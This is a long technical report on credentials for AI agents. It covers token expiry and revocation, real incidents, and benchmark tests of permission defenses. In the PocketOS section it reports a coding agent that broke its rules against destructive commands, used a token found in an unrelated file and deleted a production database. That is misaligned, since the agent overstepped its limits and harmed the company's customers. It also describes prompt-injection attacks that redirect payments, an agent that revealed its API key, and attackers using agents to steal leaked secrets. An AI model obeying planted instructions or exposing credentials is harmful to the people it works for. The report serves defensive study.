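Expiry cannot end access immediately when a company discovers a theft or withdraws a permission. Suppose the agent receives a signed token for refunds at 10:00 that expires at 10:10, and at 10:02 an administrator revokes the employee's right to issue refunds. The token still lists "refunds:create" and its signature is still valid, so a billing system that checks only the token will accept refund requests until 10:10.

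*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way to cancel OAuth tokens. A client sends the token to the authorization server, which invalidates it. The standard requires authorization servers to support this for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If the billing system verifies signed tokens without contacting the authorization server, it will also keep accepting a revoked access token until the token expires. The standard therefore suggests short-lived access tokens as one alternative. The company revokes the refresh token, and the thief's access ends when the last access token expires.

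In this arrangement, access can continue after revocation for at most the lifetime of the access token. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft for US federal agencies and their cloud suppliers, recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour and suggests single-use tokens for high-risk applications. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* rejects requests from the ministry's own teams for tokens that last longer than an hour. The policy explains that if someone stole an eight-hour token, the ministry could not cut them off until it expired.

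Introspection shortens the delay by having the billing system check with the authorization server whether a token is still active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines the exchange. If the billing system checks on every request, a revoked token stops working almost immediately, but each tool call needs an extra network round trip. Storing each result for five minutes avoids some of these trips, but a revoked token may then work for up to five minutes more. Introspection also doesn't help with the 10:02 change unless the authorization server connects the employee's lost role to the token.

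### Continuous access evaluation

Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, uses continuous access evaluation (CAE) instead of introspection, which it doesn't offer. In CAE, the authorization server notifies services of important events, such as an administrator disabling an account, resetting a password or revoking a user's refresh tokens. The services then reject the user's tokens even though they have not expired. Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes.

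*Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the security company ERNW, reports that only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect supported CAE. Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys, and Azure Storage showed no sign of support. Other companies' services cannot take part in CAE directly, so another vendor's billing system would still depend on expiry or introspection.

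Where CAE did apply, SharePoint and Teams usually rejected a revoked token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, the email service, often took up to 5 minutes. These times are rough because ERNW measured each combination of service and event only three times, but they are much shorter than the 60 to 90 minutes that Microsoft's ordinary tokens last.

Microsoft also lets CAE tokens last longer, up to 28 hours, because services can reject them early. In ERNW's test, 7 of the 33 services issued these longer tokens. By the earlier calculation, a thief who triggers none of the listed events would be able to use a stolen 28-hour token for 14 hours on average. Setting any sign-in frequency brings the lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes.

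The thief may also be able to avoid CAE. The client chooses whether to request a CAE token, so a thief with a stolen refresh token that isn't tied to a device can request an ordinary access token, which CAE events don't cancel.

For an agent, the most important gap may be that the list of events does not include removing a role or a group membership. ERNW did not test what happens when an administrator removes either. According to Microsoft, changes to group membership can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange. An administrator who removes an employee's refund role and wants the employee's agent to lose it too should therefore also revoke the employee's sessions.

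Agents that run under their own application identity need a different trigger for revocation, since they have no password to reset. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command that lets an administrator mark such an identity as compromised. Entra ID then revokes its access if its tokens support CAE. A separate policy has to block the identity from signing in again.

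*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found almost no research on ending an agent's credentials when the reason for them ends. According to the survey, most research treats credentials as settings, when they should be managed from issue to withdrawal.

### Work that continues after revocation

Even immediate revocation may not stop an agent's work. The agent may already have placed jobs in a queue, passed tasks to other agents or created new credentials. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside service. The company cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the agent's program has stopped. A remote worker then takes the message from the queue and completes the reservation.

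Zhu and Wang propose that each service refuse any action that depends on the withdrawn authority, while a shared remote worker continues under its other authorizations. Shutting down the worker instead could interrupt authorized work it is doing for someone else. In three test runs that only canceled the task or stopped new grants, the scheduled action still went through, but the service rejected it in two runs that added a check there. These were small simulations, and the method requires the company to know every service and queue that the agent's work can reach.

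An agent's authority can also change while an action waits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order is in a queue when new evidence leads the company's system to reduce the agent's trading limit. Shajari's design numbers each version of the agent's authority. The order carries number 41, but the current number is 42, so the service rejects the order until the agent gets fresh approval. A token's expiry time would not have stopped the order, since the worker might have submitted it seconds after the change, before the token expired.

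The equivalent for refunds is to check the agent's token when the money moves. If the agent queues 50 refunds at 10:01 and the billing system checks the token only then, refunds may still go out at noon, even though the token expired at 10:10.

### Threats that expiry does not address

Expiry does little to stop a manipulated agent from misusing permissions that are still active. For ticket 311, if credentials expire after each step, the agent can issue a wrong refund only during the refund step, but preventing one during that step requires limits on the amount and the invoice.

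A fast script can also do serious damage before a short-lived token expires. A stolen 10-minute token has five minutes left on average, enough for a script sending ten requests a second to make 3,000 requests. In that time, it could copy a customer list or delete a database, and the token's expiry would not undo either. Limits on the number of requests or the total value of refunds would reduce the damage.

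A short-lived token can also lead to lasting access. If it allows its holder to create API keys or add users, a thief can use it to create a credential that outlasts it and never expires. The company should keep such permissions out of ordinary agent sessions, however short they are.

### What short lifetimes cost

An agent that works for eight hours needs 48 ten-minute tokens, one at the start and 47 renewals. Shorter lifetimes leave a thief less time but add work for the authorization server:

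| Token lifetime | Average time left for a thief | Tokens for an eight-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 96 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 48 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 8 |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 1 |

Each renewal is quick, but it can fail. If one renewal in a thousand failed and the client never retried, about 4.6% of eight-hour jobs that each needed 47 renewals would be interrupted. Retrying would prevent most of these interruptions, unless the authorization server were unavailable. In a 30-minute outage, every agent with 10-minute tokens would lose access within 10 minutes. About half of the agents with one-hour tokens would not need a renewal during the outage, assuming their tokens expire at evenly spread times.

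Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes before it adopted CAE and found that they made its services less reliable and worse to use "without eliminating risks". It has not published the figures behind this finding. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers five-minute tokens as a way to make revocation practical, and it also identifies delay as the drawback. It considers an online check acceptable in most cases because networks are widely available.

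CreepScope provides little evidence about how much expiring permissions at every step slows an agent down. The attacked episodes took 41.9 seconds on average under step-by-step expiry and about 30 seconds under the two policies that limited the agent to the task's permissions. But Yu and colleagues didn't randomize the order of the runs, so the model's warm-up may account for some of the difference.

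For ticket 311, a company can avoid most of these drawbacks by issuing one 10-minute token and no refresh token. This is harder for long jobs. Suppose an agent is issuing 500 refunds overnight and its authorization expires after 300. Nobody is awake to approve more, so 200 customers wait until morning. The agent's next session must also establish which refunds went through, or it may pay some customers twice. Watson expects such interruptions to affect background programs most, and the draft's expiry times would let a client request an extension before the employee goes home. The company can also split the job into batches, each with its own short grant, and record every completed refund so that a later session can continue where the last one stopped.

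## What do real incidents show about broad and long-lived credentials?

Seven incidents from 2025 and 2026 show what can happen when an attacker or an agent obtains a credential that grants too much access or works for too long. In one, a company's own coding agent made a mistake. In the other six, attackers used stolen or leaked credentials, and in three of those cases they took the credentials from companies that stored them so that AI software could work in other applications. Five properties of a credential might have changed these outcomes: its scope, its lifetime, its audience (the service that should accept it), its binding to the client, and where it was stored.

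### PocketOS: a domain token that could delete a database

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the company's coding agent deleted the production database that its customers relied on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of production volumes. Railway carried out the request without asking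 for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The backups were stored in the same volume, so they seemed to have gone too, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of these customers.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane calls the agent's later explanation a confession, but a language model's account of its own reasons may be wrong. The deletion alone shows that the written rule failed.

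Crane wrote that nobody can restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. But in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can cover a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious.

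The narrower tokens might not have saved the database. They limit where an agent can act but not what it can do there, which Crane also complained about. If the domains belonged to production services, PocketOS would have needed a token that reached production, and the agent might have used it to delete the same volume. A token limited to domain changes would have prevented the deletion. Of the options Abdelwahab lists, only OAuth, which Railway designed for outside applications, offers permissions that specific.

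The two accounts also differ on recovery, mostly because they were written at different times. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told Crane whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS was running on the old backup. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway, which keeps separate offsite backups in case of disaster, had recovered everything. Reports also disagree on the date. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, and Crane's post puts the incident on 24 April.

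Nobody could have revoked the token within nine seconds, and a token with ten minutes left would have worked as well as one with ten years left. Expiry would have helped only if the token had already expired when the agent found it. This is plausible because the token was made for an occasional domain change, and a one-hour token would have been expired for most of its time on the disk.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway began delaying volume deletions made through its API by 48 hours so that users can undo them, as its dashboard already did. This protection applies whatever token is used. A Railway employee explained the earlier difference between the dashboard and the API in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread from a different customer who had lost a volume on 13 April. Railway also has an MCP server that uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects an agent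 can reach. However, an agent that finds an old account-wide token on the same computer can still use it to bypass the server.

### Salesloft Drift: one supplier, hundreds of customers

Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for company websites, connects to those companies' Salesforce customer databases through OAuth. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in a Google advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that a thief used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. The thief then searched the data for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

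Press accounts differ on how the theft began. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the security firm Salesloft hired. The attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded several repositories and added a guest user. The attacker later took the customers' tokens from Drift's AWS environment. Mandiant found that the attacker had also used Salesloft's GitHub personal access tokens, which let a program act as a particular user, to look for further secrets. Salesloft has since stopped using such tokens for access. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account.

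Shorter access tokens would probably have changed little, because the thief also had refresh tokens. A grant that expired every evening would have ended the thief's access, but every customer would have had to reconnect its chat agent each morning.

Binding tokens to the client they were issued to looks more promising. Salesloft told its partners that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of IP addresses. The thief connected from rented cloud servers and through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses would have blocked those connections. Sender-constrained tokens would also have blocked them if Drift had kept the private keys outside the AWS environment where the thief found the tokens.

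The stolen tokens also differed in scope. The thief took tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues explain that these tokens worked only for mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift, so the thief couldn't reach the rest of each company's email. The Salesforce tokens let the thief query customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. Support cases are sensitive because customers sometimes paste passwords into them. A chat agent that greets website visitors probably doesn't need to export support cases in bulk.

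OAuth made the cleanup easier. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for the Drift application. Salesloft later replaced the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected tokens for other services. But customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke each key themselves.

### Vercel: an employee who allowed everything

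An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites, used a work account to sign up for an office suite from the AI company Context.ai, although Vercel itself was not a customer. The suite let AI agents act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the employee granted the suite "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's settings appear to have let them grant such broad access to the company's Google Workspace.

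In March 2026, Context.ai noticed an intrusion into its AWS environment, which Trend Micro traces to malware at the company in about February. Context.ai hired the security firm CrowdStrike and shut the environment down. It didn't realize until April, partly from information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. The shutdown hadn't disabled those tokens, because they were valid at Google and nobody had revoked them there.

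According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. The attacker read environment variables, the settings in which developers often store API keys and database passwords, from what Vercel calls a limited subset of customers. These customers had not marked the variables as "sensitive", an option that prevents anyone from reading them back. Vercel warned these customers that deleting their projects would not be enough, since a stolen database password keeps working until its owner changes it.

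A narrower grant might have stopped the attack at the start, though neither company explained in its statement how a token for an office suite led to control of the whole Google account. Vercel could also have required an administrator to approve new applications, which is the principle behind MCP's enterprise-managed authorization. Expiry might have helped too. If the grant had expired after a few weeks without renewal, an employee who tried the suite once and forgot it would have left no live token for the attacker to steal.

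Customers could also protect their keys by marking them as sensitive. Vercel has since been strengthening its default settings, which is sensible because an optional setting is easy to leave off.

### Composio: a break-in at a credential broker

Composio acts as a credential broker by storing credentials for other companies' AI agents and connecting the agents to outside services. An attacker breached Composio on 21 May 2026.

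Composio (2026) counted 5,001 leaked connections to GitHub, 12 to Gmail and a few to other services, together about 0.3% of its active connections. The attacker probably also had access to a temporary store that held 5,241 of Composio's own API keys. The attacker got in through an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's systems and reported failed connections, then reached the automated systems that repair those connections, which had more extensive access. A monitoring tool needs to read error reports, so a firmer separation between reading those reports and repairing connections might have contained the attack.

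Composio told customers to check their GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 that morning. That window is about as long as the eight-hour default lifetime of GitHub's expiring user tokens, so many such tokens would have stayed valid for much of the attack. An intruder inside a broker may also be able to collect each new token as it arrives.

Which credentials Composio held mattered more. Mintlify, a customer, replaced its users' credentials for other services as a precaution, but it had never given Composio access to its GitHub and GitLab connections. Hyperagent, another customer, reported in *Composio Security Incident* (2026) that the breach had affected GitHub tokens belonging to a small number of its users.

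The attacker also used some Composio employees' Gmail tokens to get into secondary systems that let people sign in through an emailed link. Permission to read a person's email can therefore let someone log in as that person elsewhere. A company that treats "read email" as a low-risk scope should check which of its systems send sign-in links.

Revocation at Composio went much as it had at Salesloft. Composio revoked OAuth tokens across about 100 services but could not revoke most of the API keys stored by its customers' users, who had to replace them at each provider. For under 5% of connections, the provider gave Composio no way to cancel the credential. Composio also deleted all its own API keys created before late on 22 May, and customers who had not created new ones in time lost service.

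Composio then tied its remaining keys to the IP addresses each customer had recently used. This made copied keys much less useful, but it also blocked some customers whose addresses had changed. Composio later listed changes that include customer-controlled encryption keys and hashed API keys, which let a service check a key without storing a readable copy. These measures protect stored credentials well, but they protect less against an intruder who controls the running broker, because a broker has to be able to use the credentials it holds.

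### ARTEX: attackers with agents of their own

Attackers now use AI agents too, which shortens the time between a leak and its misuse. ARTEX is an open-source program whose AI agents plan and carry out break-in attempts toward a goal the operator sets. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorized security testing, and attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

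In November, Microsoft disclosed a case in which an agent searched public code on GitHub and found an application's client secret, the password a program uses to log in to Microsoft's identity service. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports that when some of its requests failed, the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help.

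Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. The accounts also differ on the software. Help Net Security places the case in a campaign built on ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general.

A client secret is more dangerous than an access token because its holder can keep requesting new tokens, so ten-minute access tokens would not have helped here. The secret had to be invalid before the agent found it, since few security teams could notice a leak and respond within five minutes. Deleting the secret from the code isn't enough, because GitHub keeps earlier versions. GitHub advises replacing a leaked secret immediately, according to Infobae.

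Where the cloud service supports it, Microsoft recommends a managed identity instead. The platform then supplies the application's credentials automatically, so developers have no secret to paste into their code. The application's secret opened the key vault because the application had permission to access it. If the application didn't need that access, removing it would have kept the agent out of the vault even with a working login.

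An attack on customers of ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers, shows how an intruder can keep access past any credential's expiry date. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that in October 2026, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX and stolen ConnectWise application credentials to try to sign in to more than 2,250 organizations' Microsoft 365 systems. Huntress, a security firm, counted more than 300 organizations where sign-ins from the attackers' address succeeded. At their fastest, the agents made over 200 sign-ins in less than four minutes with four credentials.

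In one organization, an application gave itself the highest administrator role. The intruders also added new secrets that would not expire until 2028. Neither would have been possible if the application had been unable to create credentials or assign roles. Separate credentials for each customer would have slowed the spread between organizations.

### METR: three weeks of free computing

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, lost a large amount of AI credit rather than data when attackers stole an API key for publicly available models in March 2026 (METR, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes how it happened. A researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server, using an application written with AI help. A flaw silently turned off the application's login check, leaving the application open to the internet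 for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent revealed it.

The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 of credit. The model developer had given METR the credit for free, so METR couldn't notice the theft from a growing bill. METR also had no way to cap spending on the key. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* adds that METR's ordinary experiments use so much computing that the theft didn't stand out.

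The loss averaged roughly $28,600 a day over three weeks. Replacing the key every day would not necessarily have saved most of the money, because the attacker had also added a permanent login to the researcher's server. The attacker could have copied each new key until somebody noticed the intrusion or shut the server down. A daily spending limit would have limited the loss regardless of how many keys the attacker collected. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

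A broker would have prevented the agent from revealing the key. The attacker could still have sent requests through the exposed server, but only until METR closed it.

The stolen key was still limited to METR's account for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. METR also tests unreleased models. If one key had covered both kinds of work, the attackers might have gained access to those models too.

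### Limits of the evidence

Incidents like these become public because something went wrong. When a service refuses a deletion because the token's scope is too narrow, usually the only trace is an error in a log, and when a thief finds an expired token, there may be no trace at all. Nobody publishes a security bulletin about either. We can therefore learn from these cases how broad credentials cause harm, but not how often narrow ones prevent it.

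Attackers got in partly through OAuth at Salesloft, Vercel and Composio. The OAuth grants were long-lived, some gave broad access, and a supplier held many of them in one place. A company that replaces its API keys with grants like these gains little beyond easier revocation. Short lifetimes have limits too. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found a token that expired quickly, so they looked for a way to use it while it was still valid.

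Most of these accounts also come from companies with a reputation to protect. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, Railway pointed to an account-wide token, and Context.ai drew attention to Vercel's settings. The accounts agree on much of the sequence of events, so that part is fairly trustworthy. Their explanations of what mattered most are less reliable, especially because several safeguards failed together in almost every case.

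The judgments below are inferences about what might have happened if one property had been different and everything else the same. No investigator tested them.

| Incident | Narrower scope | Shorter lifetime | Stricter audience | Binding to the client | Keeping the secret elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Would have prevented it, if limited to domain changes | Only if the token had lapsed before the agent found it | No effect | Little effect, since the agent ran on the computer that held the token | Would have prevented it, if the agent could not read the token |
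| Salesloft Drift | Less data lost per customer | Little effect while refresh tokens worked | No effect | Probably would have blocked the thief, if any keys were stored apart from the tokens | Might have prevented the theft of the tokens |
| Vercel | Might have stopped the attack early | Might have helped, if an unused grant had lapsed | No effect | Might have helped, if Context.ai kept the keys apart | Customers' keys would have been safer if marked as sensitive |
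| Composio | Less damage per connection | Little effect with an intruder inside the broker | No effect | Would have made copied keys less useful | Protected the connections that Mintlify never shared |
| Key vault theft | Would have prevented it, if the application didn't need the vault | Only if the secret had expired before the search | No effect | Probably would have made the leaked secret useless by itself | A managed identity would have left no secret to leak |
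| ConnectWise | Would have prevented the new long-lived secrets | Little effect once those secrets existed | Separate credentials per customer would have slowed the spread | Unclear, because the method of theft is unknown | Unclear for the same reason |
| METR | Already limited to public models; a spending cap would have reduced the loss | Little effect while the attacker could log in to the server | No effect | Little effect while the attacker could log in to the server | A broker would have kept the agent from revealing the key |

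## How much harm do permission limits prevent in controlled tests?

In a controlled test, researchers can run the same attack with and without permission limits, which nobody can do with a past incident. Many of these tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office software. Some of the material the agent reads contains planted instructions, such as a request to send money to an attacker.

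### Why the usual measures can mislead

A defense here means any layer that decides whether a proposed tool call may run. Researchers usually report two numbers for each defense. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. A good defense lowers the attack success rate without lowering benign utility.

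Both numbers depend on the agent's model as well as the defense. If the model ignores a planted instruction, the attack fails, even if the defense would have allowed the harmful call. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a test of two current models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 cases per condition. No attack succeeded with or without a defense, so the test showed very little about how well a defense works.

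*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The agent should change scheduled payment 7 from 1,100 to 1,200, but text planted in the notice tells it to redirect payment 6, a Spotify subscription, to an attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a general permission to update scheduled payments allows both. If the agent never attempts the second change, neither of the usual measures shows that the permission allowed it.

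### How Ajar tests a defense

Ajar is a tool that presents a defense with calls the agent never made. It starts from AgentDojo's own solution to each of 97 tasks, which lists the tool calls that complete the task, and then works as follows:

1. Ajar replays the solution up to some point, such as just after the agent reads the landlord's notice.
2. It proposes a next call to the defense and records whether the defense would allow it.
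3. It compares the answer with a label, fixed in advance, for whether the task needs that call.

Some proposed calls are copied from the task's solution. Others use a tool the task doesn't need, call a needed tool with different arguments, or carry out a planted attack. For the rent task, Ajar's proposed calls include checking the account balance, reading the wrong file and sending one cent to an attacker. Across all tasks, Ajar produced 10,471 tests, and in 9,039 of them the proposed call is not needed for the task.

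These calls differ in how much harm they could do, so Ajar weights them:

| Kind of call | Weight |
|---|---|
| Required by the task | 0 |
| Reversible read or draft that affects only the user | 1 |
| Reversible action that affects someone else | 3 |
| Irreversible action that affects only the user | 9 |
| Irreversible action that affects someone else or moves money | 27 |

Let N be the set of tests that propose an unneeded call, and let w(c) be the weight of test c. Let a(c) be 1 if the defense allows the call and 0 if it blocks it. Leakage is the weighted share of unneeded calls that the defense allows:

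leakage = Σ w(c) · a(c) / Σ w(c), with both sums taken over every c in N

Suppose a defense should block two unneeded calls on ticket 311: reading another customer's invoice (weight 1) and sending a refund to a stranger (weight 27). Its leakage is the share of the total weight it lets through, which is 1/28, or about 4%, if it blocks only the refund, and 27/28, or about 96%, if it blocks only the read.

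Sufficiency measures whether the agent can still do its job. For each task t:

sufficiency(t) = required calls that the defense allows / required calls that Ajar proposes

The overall figure is the average over 92 of the 97 tasks. It excludes five tasks because AgentDojo's success check passes before the agent has done anything. A defense needs good scores on both measures, since blocking every call would reduce leakage to zero but make the agent useless.

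The weights are a matter of judgment, but five alternative weightings left the ranking of defenses largely unchanged. The labels are a bigger concern because AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of them, and the rest follow from Ajar's construction rules. If an agent could reach the goal with a tool that the reference solution doesn't use, Ajar would still count that tool as unneeded.

### What perfect permissions would block

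Sharma and colleagues also scored four simple rules for comparison. They counted a planted attack as admitted if the defense would allow every call the attack needed, whether or not an agent would make those calls.

| Rule | Leakage | Sufficiency | Attacks admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 100% | 100% | 609 of 609 |
| Perfect list of permitted tool names | 35.5% | 100% | 99 of 609 |
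| Perfect list of permitted arguments | 0.2% | 91% | 1 of 609 |
| Block everything | 0% | 0% | 0 of 609 |

The list of tool names allows the agent exactly the operations each task needs, and this alone blocks about 84% of the planted attacks. It is like having a separate OAuth scope for every operation and choosing the scopes with hindsight. Real scopes should block fewer attacks, because they often cover several operations and a company has to choose them before the task begins. This is an inference, since nobody tested real OAuth scopes on Ajar.

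Most of the remaining attacks misuse a tool that the task needs, as in the rent example. Blocking them requires limits on arguments, such as the payment's number and recipient. The 84% figure also depends on which attacks AgentDojo includes. An attacker who knew the agent's task could choose an attack that uses only tools the task needs, which a list of allowed tools would not block.

### Five defenses compared

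The five defenses that Sharma and colleagues tested make their decisions in different ways:

- **Progent**, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, has a language model write rules about tools and arguments for each task, and revise them as the agent works.
- **CaMeL**, released by Google Research, plans the task without looking at untrusted data. Before each call, it checks where the arguments came from.
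- **AC4A**, by Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, grants an action on part of a hierarchy, such as reading calendar events in June 2026. In Ajar's tests, a model wrote these permissions once per task.
- **Permission Assistant**, by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, predicts what the user would decide. In their study of 205 people, it was right 85.1% of the time, or 66.9% without any record of the person's earlier decisions.
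- **Auto mode** is a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A classifier judges each call and, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment.

All five rely on a language model to write the rules or judge the calls. The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 5 as that model. The last two columns come from separate runs, without attacks, of the 97 tasks.

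| Defense | Leakage | Sufficiency | Attacks admitted | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |

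Progent and AC4A leaked almost the same amount, but Progent did not lower the task completion rate, while AC4A lowered it by 35 percentage points. AC4A allowed every required call in only 47 of the 92 tasks, and a single blocked call can end a task.

CaMeL admitted the fewest attacks, partly because it refused a lot of legitimate work. Besides the calls a task requires, Ajar proposes others that the task may reasonably make, such as reading the list of payments before reading the landlord's notice instead of after. Of the 1,432 calls of both kinds, CaMeL refused 41.5% and Permission Assistant 8.8%.

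Permission Assistant had no user history to learn from in the main test because AgentDojo has no real users. When Sharma and colleagues supplied a history, Permission Assistant's leakage fell to 2.2% and it let through only 4 attacks, but its sufficiency fell to 87.7%. They built that history from Ajar's labels for other tasks, so these results are close to a best case for Permission Assistant.

Auto mode's leakage is high partly because it is designed to stop dangerous actions, not unnecessary but harmless reads. When every unneeded call counts equally, its leakage rises from 30.1% to 53.7%, so it blocks the more harmful calls more often. It still admitted about one in eight of the 581 attacks on which Ajar could score it. The total is limited to 581 because Ajar could score only calls that the agent issued.

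The order of the other four is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals all overlap, and AC4A's leakage ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% over three runs with identical input. The results also depend on which model writes the rules. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Progent reduced task completion by 5.2 points and AC4A reduced it by 46.4.

### How Progent narrows permissions during a task

A Progent rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions on its arguments. If no rule covers a call, Progent blocks it. For ticket 311, the rules could develop like this:

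1. The employee asks the agent to resolve the ticket. The model writes a rule that allows reading ticket 311 and nothing else.
2. The ticket describes an overcharge. The model proposes rules for reading this customer's invoices and refunding up to $40, which need approval because they add permissions.
3. The agent finds that the invoice is number 8842. The model proposes limiting refunds to that invoice, and the change takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions.
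4. A planted instruction persuades the model to propose refunds on any invoice. This adds permissions again, so the approver can refuse it.

A separate program, called an SMT solver, classifies each change. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The solver checks by logic whether the new policy P′ satisfies

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old one did not. A manipulated model can therefore propose a dangerous rule but can't put it into force by itself. An employee who approves without reading can still let it through.

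In their own AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, Shi and colleagues cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with Progent. They automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions to imitate a careless user. The initial rules accounted for most of this drop, reducing attack success to 2.5% without any updates. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this review might not take much time.

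In Ajar's tests with Claude Sonnet 5, Progent's leakage was 16.0% when its initial rules stayed fixed and 10.3% when it could update them. Sufficiency hardly changed (88.8% and 90.2%), so the updates mostly removed permissions that the tasks didn't need. The 10.3% figure counts each distinct call once, when Ajar first proposes it. Counting every proposal throughout the task lowers the figure to 3.4%, because Progent has tightened its rules by the later steps. These results support tightening an agent's permissions as it learns more about its task, even if the company chose them well at the start.

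Narrowing permissions can also block legitimate work. Progent allowed 16 calls at one point in a task but blocked them at another, even though they were legitimate at both. It was still too permissive in places. In the rent task, it would have let the agent set the rent to 0 or 0.01 as well as 1,200.

### Forcing the agent to attempt the attack

If a model resists attacks, a test can also make the harmful call for it. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) inserted AgentDojo's attack call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if an attacker had already taken control of the model. This test is harsh but reasonable, because in a competition Muruaga cites, attackers got all 13 of the leading models tested to comply, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

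Bounded Agents, described earlier, rejects forbidden combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external message. It also checks each call against the declared task. Attacks that tried to send data or money out succeeded 75–100% of the time without this defense, depending on the setting, and never succeeded with it. The success rate of attacks that tried to alter records, such as by adding a calendar event, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. In separate runs, the defense lowered the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

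The result depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. Even with the complete list, 60.4% of InjecAgent's single-action attacks succeeded, because they misuse one permitted call rather than a combination. The defense also discards the agent's history when a session ends, so an attacker can read a document in one session and send it in the next. A company that uses short sessions would have to carry some of this history from one session to the next.

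### Giving each agent its own permissions

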